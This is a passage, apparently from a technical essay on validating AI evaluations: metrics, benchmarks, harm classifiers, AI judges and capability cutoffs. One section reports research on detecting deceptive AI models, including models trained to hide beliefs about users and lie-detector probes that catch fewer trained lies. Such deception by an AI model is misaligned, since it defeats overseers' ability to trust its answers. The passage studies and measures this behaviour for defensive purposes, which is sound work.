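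Most papers at the time claimed progress based on gains of 1 or 2 BLEU points. Differences of that size corresponded to a real improvement in human judgments about half the time.

Noise in the human ratings could partly explain the lower two rows, since raters may have missed small but real improvements. The first row is harder to explain this way, because raters found significant differences where BLEU scores showed none, and some of those differences were large. BLEU was probably missing something that people cared about.

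For each of the five metrics in this comparison, more than half of its mistakes were also made by all the others. Independent random errors would rarely overlap that much. But all five metrics used the same human-written translations for comparison and were judged against the same ratings, so a flaw in either would also produce shared mistakes. Likewise, when a developer finds that five similar multiple-choice tests agree, the agreement may come from a flaw they share.

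### Summaries in a narrow range

Peyrard (2019), in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, noted that researchers only had human ratings for computer-written summaries from competitions held in 2008 and 2009, and that newer systems mostly wrote better summaries than the best of those. He had no human ratings of better summaries, so he measured whether the metrics for grading summaries agreed with each other.

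For each of five metrics, Peyrard ran an algorithm that improves summaries by repeated selection. The resulting 160,523 summaries ranged from random to nearly the best possible score. He defined the top range as every summary that beat a standard baseline on at least one metric. Over the whole range, ROUGE-2 (which counts the word pairs a summary shares with a human-written one) and ROUGE-L (which looks for the longest shared sequence) had a tau of 0.71. This fell to 0.53 among the summaries that people had rated and to −0.19 in the top range, where most other pairs of metrics were also near zero or negative. With this much disagreement, at least some of the metrics must have departed from human judgement, but nobody could say which.

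He considered whether the top range was simply narrow, but rejected this because that range covered 38% of the full range of scores, and the human-rated summaries produced good agreement while covering only 35%. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) came to the opposite conclusion in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, finding that the metrics disagreed about any set of similar summaries, good or bad. They divided the range for each document into three bands of equal width and measured agreement within each. On a newer collection of news articles, BERTScore (a metric that compares meanings using a language model) and ROUGE-2 had a tau of 0.70 over the whole range, but 0.32 in the low band, 0.41 in the middle and 0.36 at the top.

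Bhandari and colleagues' result makes it unlikely that quality alone was responsible, but it doesn't explain why Peyrard's human-rated summaries produced such good agreement in a range of similar width. Part of the answer may be how each study chose its groups. Suppose two metrics are unrelated, and each puts half of 100 summaries above the baseline. Then 25 summaries are above it on both metrics, 50 on exactly one and 25 on neither. Peyrard's rule removes the last 25. Every remaining summary that falls short on the first metric must then be above the baseline on the second, which creates a negative relationship between the unrelated metrics. Bhandari and colleagues grouped summaries by their average score over all the metrics, which has a similar but milder effect, because a summary with a low score on one metric needs a high score on another to reach the same average. A developer can avoid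 this by grouping models by something other than the scores being compared, such as expert labels.

Peyrard optimised summaries for one metric at a time, to imitate how researchers tune their systems. Some of the disagreement between metrics on high-scoring summaries could therefore come from summaries that exploit one metric's weaknesses. If so, the scores would reflect the wrong quantity, and a larger sample would not fix that. Peyrard acknowledged that future systems may not produce summaries like his.

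Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, tested metrics against human ratings. They surveyed recent papers and found that a new system typically beat the previous ones by about 0.5 points on ROUGE-1, which counts single words shared with a reference summary. But researchers had validated ROUGE on sets of systems that differed by 5 or 10 points. They used two collections, SummEval with 16 systems and REALSumm with 25, in which people had rated 100 summaries from each system. They compared each metric's ranking of the systems with the human ranking, first over all pairs of systems and then over the pairs with the closest metric scores.

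| Metric and collection | Tau, all pairs | Tau, close pairs | Same order as people, close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, SummEval | 0.45 | 0.08 | 54% |
| ROUGE-1, REALSumm | 0.73 | 0.0 | 50% |
| BERTScore, SummEval | 0.77 | 0.42 | 71% |

For ROUGE-1, the close pairs are less than 0.5 points apart. For BERTScore, they are the closest 20% of pairs. (The percentages follow from the taus.)

ROUGE did about as well as chance when the difference between systems was of the size researchers usually reported. But the evidence is weak, because sixteen systems make 120 pairs, and the closest 20% are only 24. A tau of 0.08 means that 13 of the 24 were ranked correctly, and a tau of 0.42 means that 17 were. Even if the pairs were independent, 13 successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 33% to 74%. ROUGE's rate over all pairs in the same collection was about 73%, just inside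 that interval. Deutsch and colleagues say that it is hard to reach a definitive conclusion with so few pairs.

Their other change was to calculate each metric's score on all 11,490 articles in the test set, as researchers do in practice. Earlier studies had used only the 100 summaries that people had rated. The larger sample removed about 99% of the random variation in the metric scores, so the disagreement among close pairs must come either from ROUGE measuring the wrong quantity or from noise in the human ratings. The human ratings were certainly noisy. When Deutsch and colleagues simulated repeating them on a different sample of articles, the two human rankings had a tau of at most 0.8 to 0.85 over all systems, and similar systems must be harder to rank than that.

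They recommend that researchers collect direct comparisons between similar systems instead of rating a wide variety of systems one at a time. A developer who can afford only a few expert labels would ask the experts which of two similar models gives better laboratory help.

Newer work on summaries also suggests that metrics measure the wrong thing. *References Matter* (2025) took documents that several people had summarised and used metrics to score each person's summary against the others. Human-written summaries should rank near the top of any quality scale, but their scores were often low and varied widely. ROUGE counts shared words, so it can give a low score to a good summary that is worded differently from the others.

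### Whether newer translation metrics have the same problem

Translation researchers have largely moved on from counting shared words. Many recent metrics are neural networks trained on human ratings or large language models prompted to give a grade. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 automatic raters over 16 language pairs. By then, WMT had replaced the ordinary correlation between systems with soft pairwise accuracy, which compares pairs of systems and is less sensitive to outliers.

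Raters built on large language models were best at identifying the better of two translation systems. They did worse at comparing translations of a single passage. On that task, three older metrics that use a human-written translation (YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore) beat both the language models and the recently successful metrics trained on ratings. Lavie and colleagues call this result surprising and say it needs more analysis.

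It isn't clear how much of this difference comes from noise. A comparison between systems averages over many passages, so random errors mostly cancel out, which can't happen with a single passage. That could explain why every rater finds single passages harder. It can't easily explain why the order of the raters changes, unless language models make larger random errors that cancel out when averaged. The system-level result also covers about 20 translation systems per language pair, which the organisers chose to include a wide range of quality, so it doesn't establish that language models can rank the best few.

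For 14 of the 16 language pairs, Lavie and colleagues collected two separate human ratings of each translation. This let them estimate the noise in the ratings by treating one rater as a metric and measuring how well that person agreed with the other. They also concentrated the human ratings on the half of the passages that systems had translated most differently, since near-identical translations are little help in judging which system is better.

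Noise can't explain some other findings from the same conference. Specially written tests showed that automatic raters still give credit to fluent text unrelated to the original. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that automatic rankings may favour systems that re-rank their outputs. Such a system generates many candidate translations and keeps the one that a scoring program rates highest. If that program resembles the metric later used to rank the systems, the system's metric score rises more than its quality does. Two equally good systems could then have quite different scores, and testing them on more text would only measure the difference more precisely. For this reason, the organisers treat their human evaluation as the official ranking.

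WMT (2026) accepted entries for the next round until 2 August and will hold its conference on 28 and 29 October, so no findings were available by early October 2026.

### Benchmarks and similar language models

Benchmarks can fail to separate language models of similar ability because they contain too few questions of the right difficulty. Questions that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, don't help tell the models apart. In *STEM*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied six benchmarks using Qwen3, a family of eight open models with 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. They classed only 20.07% of the questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and 34.80% of those in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, as being of intermediate difficulty.

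Hu and colleagues didn't measure whether benchmarks agree less when models are similar, but the official scores they reprint for all eight models are enough to check. The table shows how many pairs of models the other benchmarks put in the same order as MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge with about 12,000 questions.

| Benchmark | Pairs involving the three smallest models (18) | Pairs among the five largest (10) | All pairs (28) |
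|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 18 | 10 | 28 |
| SuperGPQA | 18 | 10 | 28 |
| GSM8K | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| GPQA | 18 | 7 | 25 |
| MATH | 18 | 7 | 25 |

All five benchmarks agree with MMLU-Pro on every pair that involves a very small model, and every disagreement is among the five largest. GPQA's tau with MMLU-Pro is 0.79 over all the models and 0.4 among those five. But MMLU and SuperGPQA, two other large tests of academic knowledge, agree with MMLU-Pro as closely among those five as over all the models. Benchmarks can still agree on how to rank similar models if the tests are long and measure much the same thing.

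GPQA's disagreements are probably noise. Hu and colleagues see its irregular scores as a sign that models had memorised some of the questions. For example, the model with 8 billion parameters scored 44.44% and the one with 14 billion scored 39.90%, which match 88 and 79 right answers out of 198. The difference is 4.5 percentage points, and the standard error of a difference between two models on a test that short is about 5. The models may still have memorised some questions, but chance could also explain these scores.

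MATH is a different matter. The 14-billion model scored 62.02% and the 30-billion model 59.04%, a gap of three points on a test with 5,000 questions. That is about three standard errors, so choosing different questions of the same type probably wouldn't reverse it. On MMLU-Pro the same two models are almost tied, at 61.03% and 61.49%. The smaller model appears to be better at mathematics and about equal in general knowledge, which is a small real example of the difference between models A and B. (The larger model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so its size is a poor guide to its ability.)

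Hu and colleagues' own remedy wouldn't reveal such a difference. They keep only the questions that every model below a certain size answers wrongly and every larger model answers correctly, then place a new model by how far up this ladder of questions it gets. The method saves effort, and the questions it keeps do separate models of different sizes. But it discards every question that the 14-billion model answers correctly and the 30-billion model doesn't, so the remaining questions must agree with the order of sizes.

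They judge benchmarks in a similar way. Their reference ranking weights each benchmark by the spread of the models' scores on it multiplied by how closely those scores follow the logarithm of model size. A benchmark can therefore get a high weight by separating the smallest model from one almost 400 times its size, even if it can't separate neighbouring models.

The Qwen3 table contains eight models from one family, all well behind the leading models of 2026, so it can illustrate the check but provides little evidence about how benchmarks behave at the frontier. A developer could run the same comparison on its own recent releases with little extra work, since it already has the scores.

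### Why it isn't enough that stronger models score higher

Psychologists sometimes validate a test by giving it to groups they already know to differ, such as people with and without depression. If the scores differ as expected, this known-groups comparison counts in favour of the test. AI developers make the same argument when they point out that stronger models score higher on their evaluation.

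How much a correct ranking supports the evaluation depends on what else would produce the same ranking. Suppose the evaluation measures either virology skill or only general skill. Both hypotheses predict almost with certainty that the newest model will outscore one from 2023, so that result hardly favours either, and even a thousand such comparisons would give almost no evidence. Now suppose the developer compares ten independent pairs of models with the same general skill but different virology skill. A valid evaluation would rank 76% of such pairs correctly, as the noise model does when the gap is 1, while an evaluation that measured only general skill would rank 50% correctly. If the evaluation ranks eight of the ten pairs correctly, that result is about 6.6 times as likely if it measures virology skill as if it measures only general skill.

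*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses terms from psychological testing to work out which evidence supports which claims. It separates a criterion, which researchers can observe directly, from a construct, which they can only infer. For example, the share of textbook algebra questions that a model answers correctly is a criterion, and mathematical reasoning is a construct. Doing well on Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a model can also solve textbook algebra. Claiming that the model reasons like a human expert would require much more evidence, because that claim is much further from what was measured.

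By this standard, inferring from a virology score that a model would substantially help a novice is a large step. Salaudeen and colleagues note that such inferences already matter legally as well as scientifically, because Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

Two kinds of validity are especially useful near a capability threshold. Convergent validity means that a test correlates with other measures of the same construct. Discriminant validity means that it distinguishes constructs that should be distinct. Over a wide range of models, almost any two tests correlate strongly, so convergent evidence is easy to get and discriminant evidence is impossible to get. Among models of similar general skill, a virology test that measures virology should correlate more strongly with other virology tests, and with specialists' judgements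 of the models' laboratory help, than with a mathematics test. If it correlates about equally with all of them, it is a general benchmark that uses virology questions.

Running this check properly takes more models than most developers have. A developer needs about 27 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an evaluation that ranks 76% of pairs correctly from one that guesses. If the models are half as far apart, so that a valid evaluation would rank only 64% of pairs correctly, the developer needs about 100. Pairs that share a model or come from the same family count for less. A developer with a dozen models can still find out that an evaluation is bad, as Mathur and colleagues did with YiSi-2 using 20 systems, but can rarely show that one is good.

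## Checking classifiers and AI judges on borderline outputs

Case mix also affects the accuracy of classifiers and AI judges that label single outputs, and their mistakes carry over into the scores used to rank models. Suppose a judge correctly marks 99% of clear successes and clear failures, but only 70% of half-right answers. If 5% of a weak model's answers are half right, the judge marks about 97.6% of that model's answers correctly. If 40% of the answers from a model near the threshold are half right, it marks only 87.4% correctly. If half of the half-right answers deserve a pass but the judge passes 70% of all half-right answers, these mistakes raise the weak model's score by 1 point and the other model's by 8. Marking more answers won't remove this difference, because the judge will still pass too many half-right ones.

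### Lightly edited writing

Detectors of AI-written text are the clearest example, because developers mostly designed them to tell purely human text from purely AI text. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) set the cutoffs of 12 detectors using 300 human texts written before language models were widely used and 300 entirely AI-generated texts. Most detectors were 70% to 88% accurate on these, and wrongly flagged 1% to 8% of the human texts. They then had five language models polish the human texts to different degrees, and kept about 14,700 versions whose meaning stayed close to the original.

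GLTR, a detector that relies on word statistics, flagged 7% of the untouched texts. It flagged 27% when the instruction was to change only 1% of the words, and 41% when GPT-4o made "extremely minor" edits. The commercial detectors also flagged many texts after extremely minor edits by an older model, Llama 2 7B: ZeroGPT flagged 32%, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65%.

Whether those flags are mistakes depends on what "AI-generated" means. But under any definition, a detector that measured AI involvement would flag more texts as that involvement grew, and several detectors didn't. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.1% of texts with 1% of the words changed and 9.6% with 75% changed. The trend may be flatter because versions that strayed from the original meaning were discarded, which removed some of the most heavily rewritten texts.

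A newer detector does respond to the degree of AI editing. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) tested it on 936 human drafts and three AI-edited versions of each, comparing them all with the same 936 fully AI-generated texts. All drafts counted as human, no matter how much AI had edited them.

| Share of the human draft that AI edited | Area under the curve | AI texts caught when 5% of human drafts are flagged |
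|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 79% |
| 20–40% | 0.88 | 69% |
| 40–60% | 0.82 | 58% |
| 60–80% | 0.78 | 52% |

Only the negatives change from row to row, and accuracy falls steadily as they come to resemble the positives.

Some detectors also measure the wrong thing. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing and found that detectors based on word statistics were often more likely to flag the edited version, apparently because they were responding to polished English. Detectors that compare likelihoods were less affected.

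A detector's results on one set of edits don't carry over well to another. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of human abstracts after a light edit by a language model, while GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. Their order was reversed in Saha and Feizi's test. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), GPT-4o, used as a detector, correctly classified 99.2% of unedited human articles. After Llama 3 70B polished the articles, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 95.3% at 10% polishing and 87.0% at 25%.

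### Harmless requests that look harmful

Developers of harm classifiers recognised early that obviously harmful and obviously harmless requests make too easy a test. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024) includes harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its classifier wrongly flags only 4.8% of these prompts.

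These prompts resemble LeBel's patients with inflamed bowels, who tested positive but had no cancer. They are hard for a crude test, but a careful reader can tell they are harmless. XSTest's safe prompts don't cover requests that are borderline because they are slightly harmful.

*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlexBench, a benchmark of 4,000 prompts and responses that annotators sorted into five tiers: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. A strict policy treats only benign items as safe, a moderate policy also allows the low tier, and a loose policy allows everything up to the moderate tier. Ding and colleagues adjusted each classifier's cutoff to each policy and measured accuracy by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are right. The last row of the table is calculated from the make-up of the benchmark.

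| Classifier | XSTest prompts | FlexBench, strict | FlexBench, moderate | FlexBench, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 95 | 79 | 74 | 59 |
| BingoGuard | 95 | 82 | 73 | 68 |
| Qwen3Guard | 91 | 83 | 75 | 67 |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 87 | 67 | 54 | 57 |
| Flagging everything | – | 67 | 55 | 40 |

Ding and colleagues conclude that classifiers are brittle when the policy changes, but much of the drop in F1 from the strict policy to the loose one occurs because fewer items count as unsafe. Half the items are unsafe under the strict policy and a quarter under the loose one. If Qwen3Guard had a sensitivity and specificity of 83% under both, its F1 would still drop from 83 to 71. Its actual F1 under the loose policy was 67.

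The last row is more damaging. Under the strict policy, LlamaGuard 3 scored 66.67, exactly what a classifier would score by flagging every item. On responses, WildGuard matched such a classifier to two decimal places under both the strict and moderate policies. Apparently, the best cutoff Ding and colleagues could find for it flagged every response. A classifier with an F1 of 95 on XSTest can therefore be useless for separating harmless responses from slightly harmful ones.

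### AI judges and close pairs of answers

A reward model is a program that scores answers, mainly so that developers can train a language model to produce better ones. *RewardBench* (2024) tested reward models on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. One model chose the better answer in 98.3% of ordinary chat pairs and 65.8% of hard ones. Another scored 97.8% on the ordinary pairs and 50.7% on the hard ones, about what guessing would achieve.

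*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that the best models exceeded 95% overall on RewardBench. It also warns that the two responses in some RewardBench pairs came from different language models, so a judge could choose by style. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results when developers used them in training.

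*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, on which models score about 20 points lower. Some of the drop comes from the format, because a judge must pick the one right answer out of four instead of two. In the noise model, a judge that picks the better of two answers 95% of the time would pick the best of four 88% of the time, and a judge at 90% would drop to 78%. The format may therefore explain 7 to 12 of the 20 points, and harder comparisons the rest. The best model in the paper's table scored 98% at spotting off-topic answers but 66% at checking whether an answer obeyed a precise instruction, such as avoiding a certain letter.

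Judges also have to compare similar answers in ordinary use. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had a judge score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels across all the answers, but at 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Some prompts get better answers than others, which raises the overall correlation much as outliers do for translation metrics. Picking the answer with the highest score captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over a random choice, partly because the judge gave tied scores in 67% of comparisons. Showing the judge two answers together and asking which was better captured 61%.

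Judges also differ most on ambiguous items. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 combinations of judge model, prompt and rating scale on marking answers right or wrong. The combinations averaged 96.5% accuracy, and swapping one judge model for another changed accuracy by 1.2 points on average. On ambiguous items, the difference was 12.7 points. If "ambiguous" means that the judges disagreed, selecting items this way accounts for some of the increase. The paper's measure of leniency fell from 81% to 52% when the instructions became longer and more detailed, although accuracy hardly changed.

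In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) argue that mistakes on close pairs matter little. They use the Bradley–Terry model, in which each item has a strength θ and the chance that item i beats item j is 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)). If the strengths differ by 0.2, the stronger item should win 55% of the time, so a verdict for the weaker item is nearly as likely as a correct one and barely affects the ranking. If they differ by 3, the stronger item should win 95% of the time, and a verdict for the weaker item is strong evidence that the judge is wrong.

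To test this, they had six AI judges compare pairs of school texts and pairs of student essays twice, with the order swapped the second time. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict both times for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter. A judge's consistency on distant pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with how well it reproduced the human ranking, compared with 0.25 for consistency on close pairs. These correlations are based on only 12 combinations of judge and collection.

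The argument is sound for ranking 200 essays. But a developer comparing two similar models has only close comparisons, and Brocai and Becker accept that these will matter more for leaderboards of closely matched models. The argument also relies on the errors on close pairs averaging out. When swapping the order of the texts changed GPT-5.4-mini's verdict, the model had favoured the text it saw first 97% of the time on the school texts and 3% of the time on the essays. Judging each pair in both orders cancels this particular bias, but a developer who measured it on one collection and corrected for it on the other would have made the bias worse.

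### Lie detectors and the shortage of known lies

Testing a lie detector requires examples of AI models lying, which are hard to identify with confidence. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the numbers inside a model as it processes text. They reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive replies and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, replicated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the cutoff. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies.

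Unlike that correction, the choice of negatives is a matter of case mix. Cooney and colleagues set the cutoff for their own version of the probe so that it flagged 1% of replies to a collection of everyday instructions. These replies are equivalent to healthy controls, so the 1% false alarm rate is a poor guide to the rate among honest replies to suspicious questions.

Cooney and colleagues first tested detectors on models instructed to lie about trivia. They then trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female. For negatives, they used questions of the same form about things the model wasn't hiding, such as whether it knew the user's age. The table gives median results for the same base models. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

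| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Area under the curve, instructed lies | Area under the curve, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on its answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

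The first probe's balanced accuracy on trained lies is close to chance, but its area under the ROC curve is 0.75. If its scores for lies and honest replies formed bell curves of the same width, the best cutoff would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. So the probe separates lies from honest replies less well than before, and the cutoff chosen on everyday instructions is also wrong for the new cases.

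Trained lies may differ from instructed ones without being more borderline. When Cooney and colleagues instructed unaltered models to hide the user's gender, the first and third detectors still did badly, so training was not the main cause of their poor results. The second reached 0.85 on those instructed lies, so training the behaviour into the model probably caused its decline. The way researchers create the positives affects the result, as it does for audits checked on altered models.

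In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain why better examples are scarce. They want to detect strategic deception, where a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. A model that gives wrong answers to anyone called Alice may only have acquired a reflex, like a dog that has learned that whining at the door gets it let out. To tell the two apart, researchers have to change the situation and see whether the behaviour adapts to what the listener believes.

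A model may also treat a test as fiction. One test casts the model as a secret service agent and checks whether it lies to the President about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its rigid posture, as if writing a story, but the test would still label the reply dishonest. Instructions can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different AI model, and found it very hard to convince it otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may have been sincere.

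Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so one workaround is to label a reply deceptive if that reasoning states an intent to deceive. Smith and colleagues point out that this labels all unstated deception as honest. Only the clear-cut cases of deception are then counted as positives. Cooney and colleagues kept only replies whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief, and they acknowledge that this favoured their fourth detector, an AI judge that reads the reasoning. That judge scored 0.82 on the trained lies.

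### Building a set that includes borderline outputs

As with the choice of models, the outputs should resemble those the judge will mark in use. Examples written to test the judge tend to be clear-cut, because the writer has a label in mind. But a plain random sample may contain few borderline outputs. If a judge is right about 70% of borderline outputs, a developer needs about 320 of them to measure that to within 5 percentage points. If they make up 5% of all outputs, the developer would have to label about 6,500 outputs to find that many. The two-phase design reduces the careful labelling needed here too. The developer quickly grades a large sample, then carefully labels a smaller set drawn mostly from the middle grades.

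The judge's own confidence is a poor way to find the middle grades. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), which had AI judges compare the relevance of two passages, one judge's average confidence was 0.979 when it was right and 0.964 when it was wrong.

People should grade each output on a scale instead of choosing between two labels. Separate scales for severity and ambiguity are useful, because a request can be mildly harmful but unambiguous, or ambiguous but potentially very harmful. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) grades how harmful content is within each category, so that statistics about self-harm count as low severity. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) uses a five-point scale for how open a request's wording is to a harmless reading.

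Several people should label each output independently, without seeing any AI's verdict. Ding and colleagues had an AI suggest labels for their annotators to correct, which raised the pace from about 25 items an hour to 90. People who start from a suggestion may accept it too often, and a classifier that resembles the AI that made the suggestions would then look more accurate than it is.

Disputed outputs should stay in the set with all their labels. Ding and colleagues had a senior annotator settle disagreements, and Malik and colleagues labelled an answer's factual accuracy only when two AI judges agreed. Both are reasonable ways to get clean labels, but the first hides which items were doubtful and the second removes them, much as researchers removed unreadable heart scans.

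Finally, the developer should report accuracy for each grade, along with the number of outputs in that grade and the grade's share of outputs in real use. Readers can then weight the accuracy figures to match their own mix of grades, as in the example of the half-right answers. A single grade may contain few outputs. *BingoGuard* (2025) sorts the 988 harmful items in its test set into four levels, and the lowest level has 128, enough to measure a detection rate of 70% to within about 8 points.

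### Whether borderline outputs have a true label

Some borderline outputs have no true label, so no judge can be accurate on them. Whether this is true of a given output depends on why people disagree about it.

Two virologists may disagree about whether a model's advice would rescue a failing cell culture, but an experiment could settle the question. A correct label exists in such cases, even though people are unsure of it, so accuracy has its usual meaning and better evidence brings the labels closer to the truth. If five specialists are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 84% of the time, but a majority vote doesn't help if they all learned the same wrong rule of thumb.

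Suppose a student writes an essay and an AI rewrites a third of the sentences. Two teachers could watch every keystroke and still disagree about whether the essay is "AI-generated", because the category has no sharp boundary. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) says that the definition becomes blurred for such essays. A developer can distinguish this vagueness from disagreement about the facts by giving labellers more information. If the labellers then agree, they were disagreeing about the facts, but if they still disagree when they know everything relevant, the category is vague.

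When a category is vague, a developer can still measure accuracy by choosing a cutoff and stating where it is. Ding and colleagues applied three cutoffs to the same items. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) replaces two labels with four, ranging from human-written to fully AI-generated, while *MixDetect* (2026) argues for measuring how much of a text AI has edited. Fast-DetectGPT would be a poor measure of AI involvement wherever the cutoff was set, because its verdicts barely changed between the least and most edited texts.

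A developer can also compare the judge with the split in people's opinions. Suppose that 60% of people call each of 100 replies harmful. Yes-or-no verdicts on these replies can agree with a randomly chosen person at most 60% of the time, so a judge that agrees 58% of the time is close to the maximum and must match the majority on 90 of the 100. A developer who knew only the 58% figure might discard a good judge. If the judge gives probabilities, it should give each of these replies about a 60% probability of being harmful.

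Labelling deception raises both a factual question and a definitional one. Whether a model believes what it denies is in principle a question of fact, though Smith and colleagues allow that it may have no definite answer for current models. Whether playing a lying character counts as deception depends on the definition, which a developer can choose before labelling. To find out what the model believes, the developer needs evidence from outside the reply, such as how the model behaves when the same belief matters in another task. Cooney and colleagues checked this by asking models with a hidden belief about the user's gender to translate sentences into languages where the grammar depends on it.

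## Placing precision and the cutoff at the decision threshold

Suppose a developer's weak models pass 5% to 15% of the tasks in an evaluation and its strong models pass 80% to 95%. Every cutoff from 16% to 79% has a sensitivity and specificity of 100% on these models, so the developer can't use the validation to choose among them. If the next three models score 30%, 48% and 66%, a cutoff of 20% classifies all three as past the capability threshold, a cutoff of 60% classifies one as past it, and a cutoff of 75% classifies none.

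Testing more weak and strong models wouldn't narrow the range unless some of them scored in the gap. Setting the cutoff at the midpoint doesn't help either, because the midpoint depends on which models the developer happened to test. It is 47.5%, but it would have been 37.5% if the developer had included a strong model that scored 60%. To place the cutoff, the developer needs models near the threshold, or people who can judge how such a model would score.

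### How examiners set a passing score

Examiners face the same problem when they decide what score should earn a licence or a diploma. *Passing Scores* (Livingston and Zieky, 1982), a manual for choosing such scores, describes two methods that start from real test takers. *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* (Zieky and Perie) reprints much of the manual.

In the borderline group method, judges pick out people whose skill is "not quite adequate and yet not really inadequate", and the cutoff is the median score of that group. If the scores cluster, the method is working. If they scatter, the judges may disagree about the standard, may be judging something the test doesn't measure, or may have put people in the group only because their skills were hard to assess.

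For AI, a developer would need several models that experts place right at the threshold. These would be easy to confuse with models nobody has managed to label. Hong and colleagues' trial left its models with an uncertain label, but that doesn't make them borderline. The group will also be small, so the estimate will be imprecise. If five independent borderline models score 38%, 44%, 52%, 57% and 66%, the median is 52%, but the 94% confidence interval for the median of all such models runs from 38% to 66%.

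In the contrasting groups method, judges sort test takers into qualified and unqualified without seeing their scores. The examiner calculates the percentage of test takers at each score who are qualified, smooths the percentages, and puts the cutoff where they reach 50%. The cutoff moves if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. A developer that considers missing a dangerous model nine times as bad as a false alarm would put the cutoff at the score where 10% of models with that score are past the danger threshold.

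Despite its name, this method doesn't work with extreme groups, because they leave no test takers at the scores in between. Livingston and Zieky recommend spreading the sample evenly over the range where the cutoff might lie, for example with ten people for every five points. Covering scores from 16% to 79% this way would take about 130 models. Zieky and Perie suggest at least 100 test takers at each level, or 200 for two levels, and no developer has that many independent models labelled by experts.

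A cutoff set by the contrasting groups method also depends on the case mix. Suppose that errors and model abilities in the noise model both have a standard deviation of 1. If the group's abilities are centred on the threshold, the method puts the cutoff at a score of 0. If they are centred one unit below it, the cutoff is 1, because a score just above 0 then usually comes from a model below the threshold whose error raised its score. Truly borderline models have a median score of 0 in both groups, so a cutoff set by the borderline group method transfers better from one batch of models to the next.

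Both methods need judges who know the test takers' skills, know what level is required, and have no reason to be strict or lenient. A developer's own staff may know the model best, but they have an interest in the verdict. Outside specialists don't have that interest, but they may need weeks with the model before they can judge it.

When no borderline model is available, examiners can ask judges about the questions. In Angoff's method, each judge estimates the chance that a borderline test taker would answer each question correctly, and the sum of these chances is the cutoff. A panel of virologists could do this for a model that is just able to give a novice substantial help. Zieky and Perie suggest 10 to 15 judges. But the virologists would be imagining a model they may never have seen, and they might assume that anyone who knows the hard facts also knows the easy practical steps, which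 is less likely to be true of a model than of a person. Livingston and Zieky want examiners who use a method like this to check it against real scores.

### Item response theory

Even a well-placed cutoff is of little use if the score is too noisy to show which side of it a model is on. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, helps evaluators choose tasks ("items") that reduce the noise near the cutoff. It uses a table of which test takers passed which tasks to estimate every task's difficulty and every test taker's ability together.

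In its common two-parameter form, the chance that a model passes a task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is the task's discrimination. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a task in place of the second competitor. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. Discrimination determines how quickly P changes on either side of that point. A model whose ability is half a unit above the task's difficulty passes 62% of the time if a = 1 and 82% if a = 3.

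The scale has no natural units, so researchers usually fix it by assuming abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) did this for 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, treating a safe response as a correct answer.

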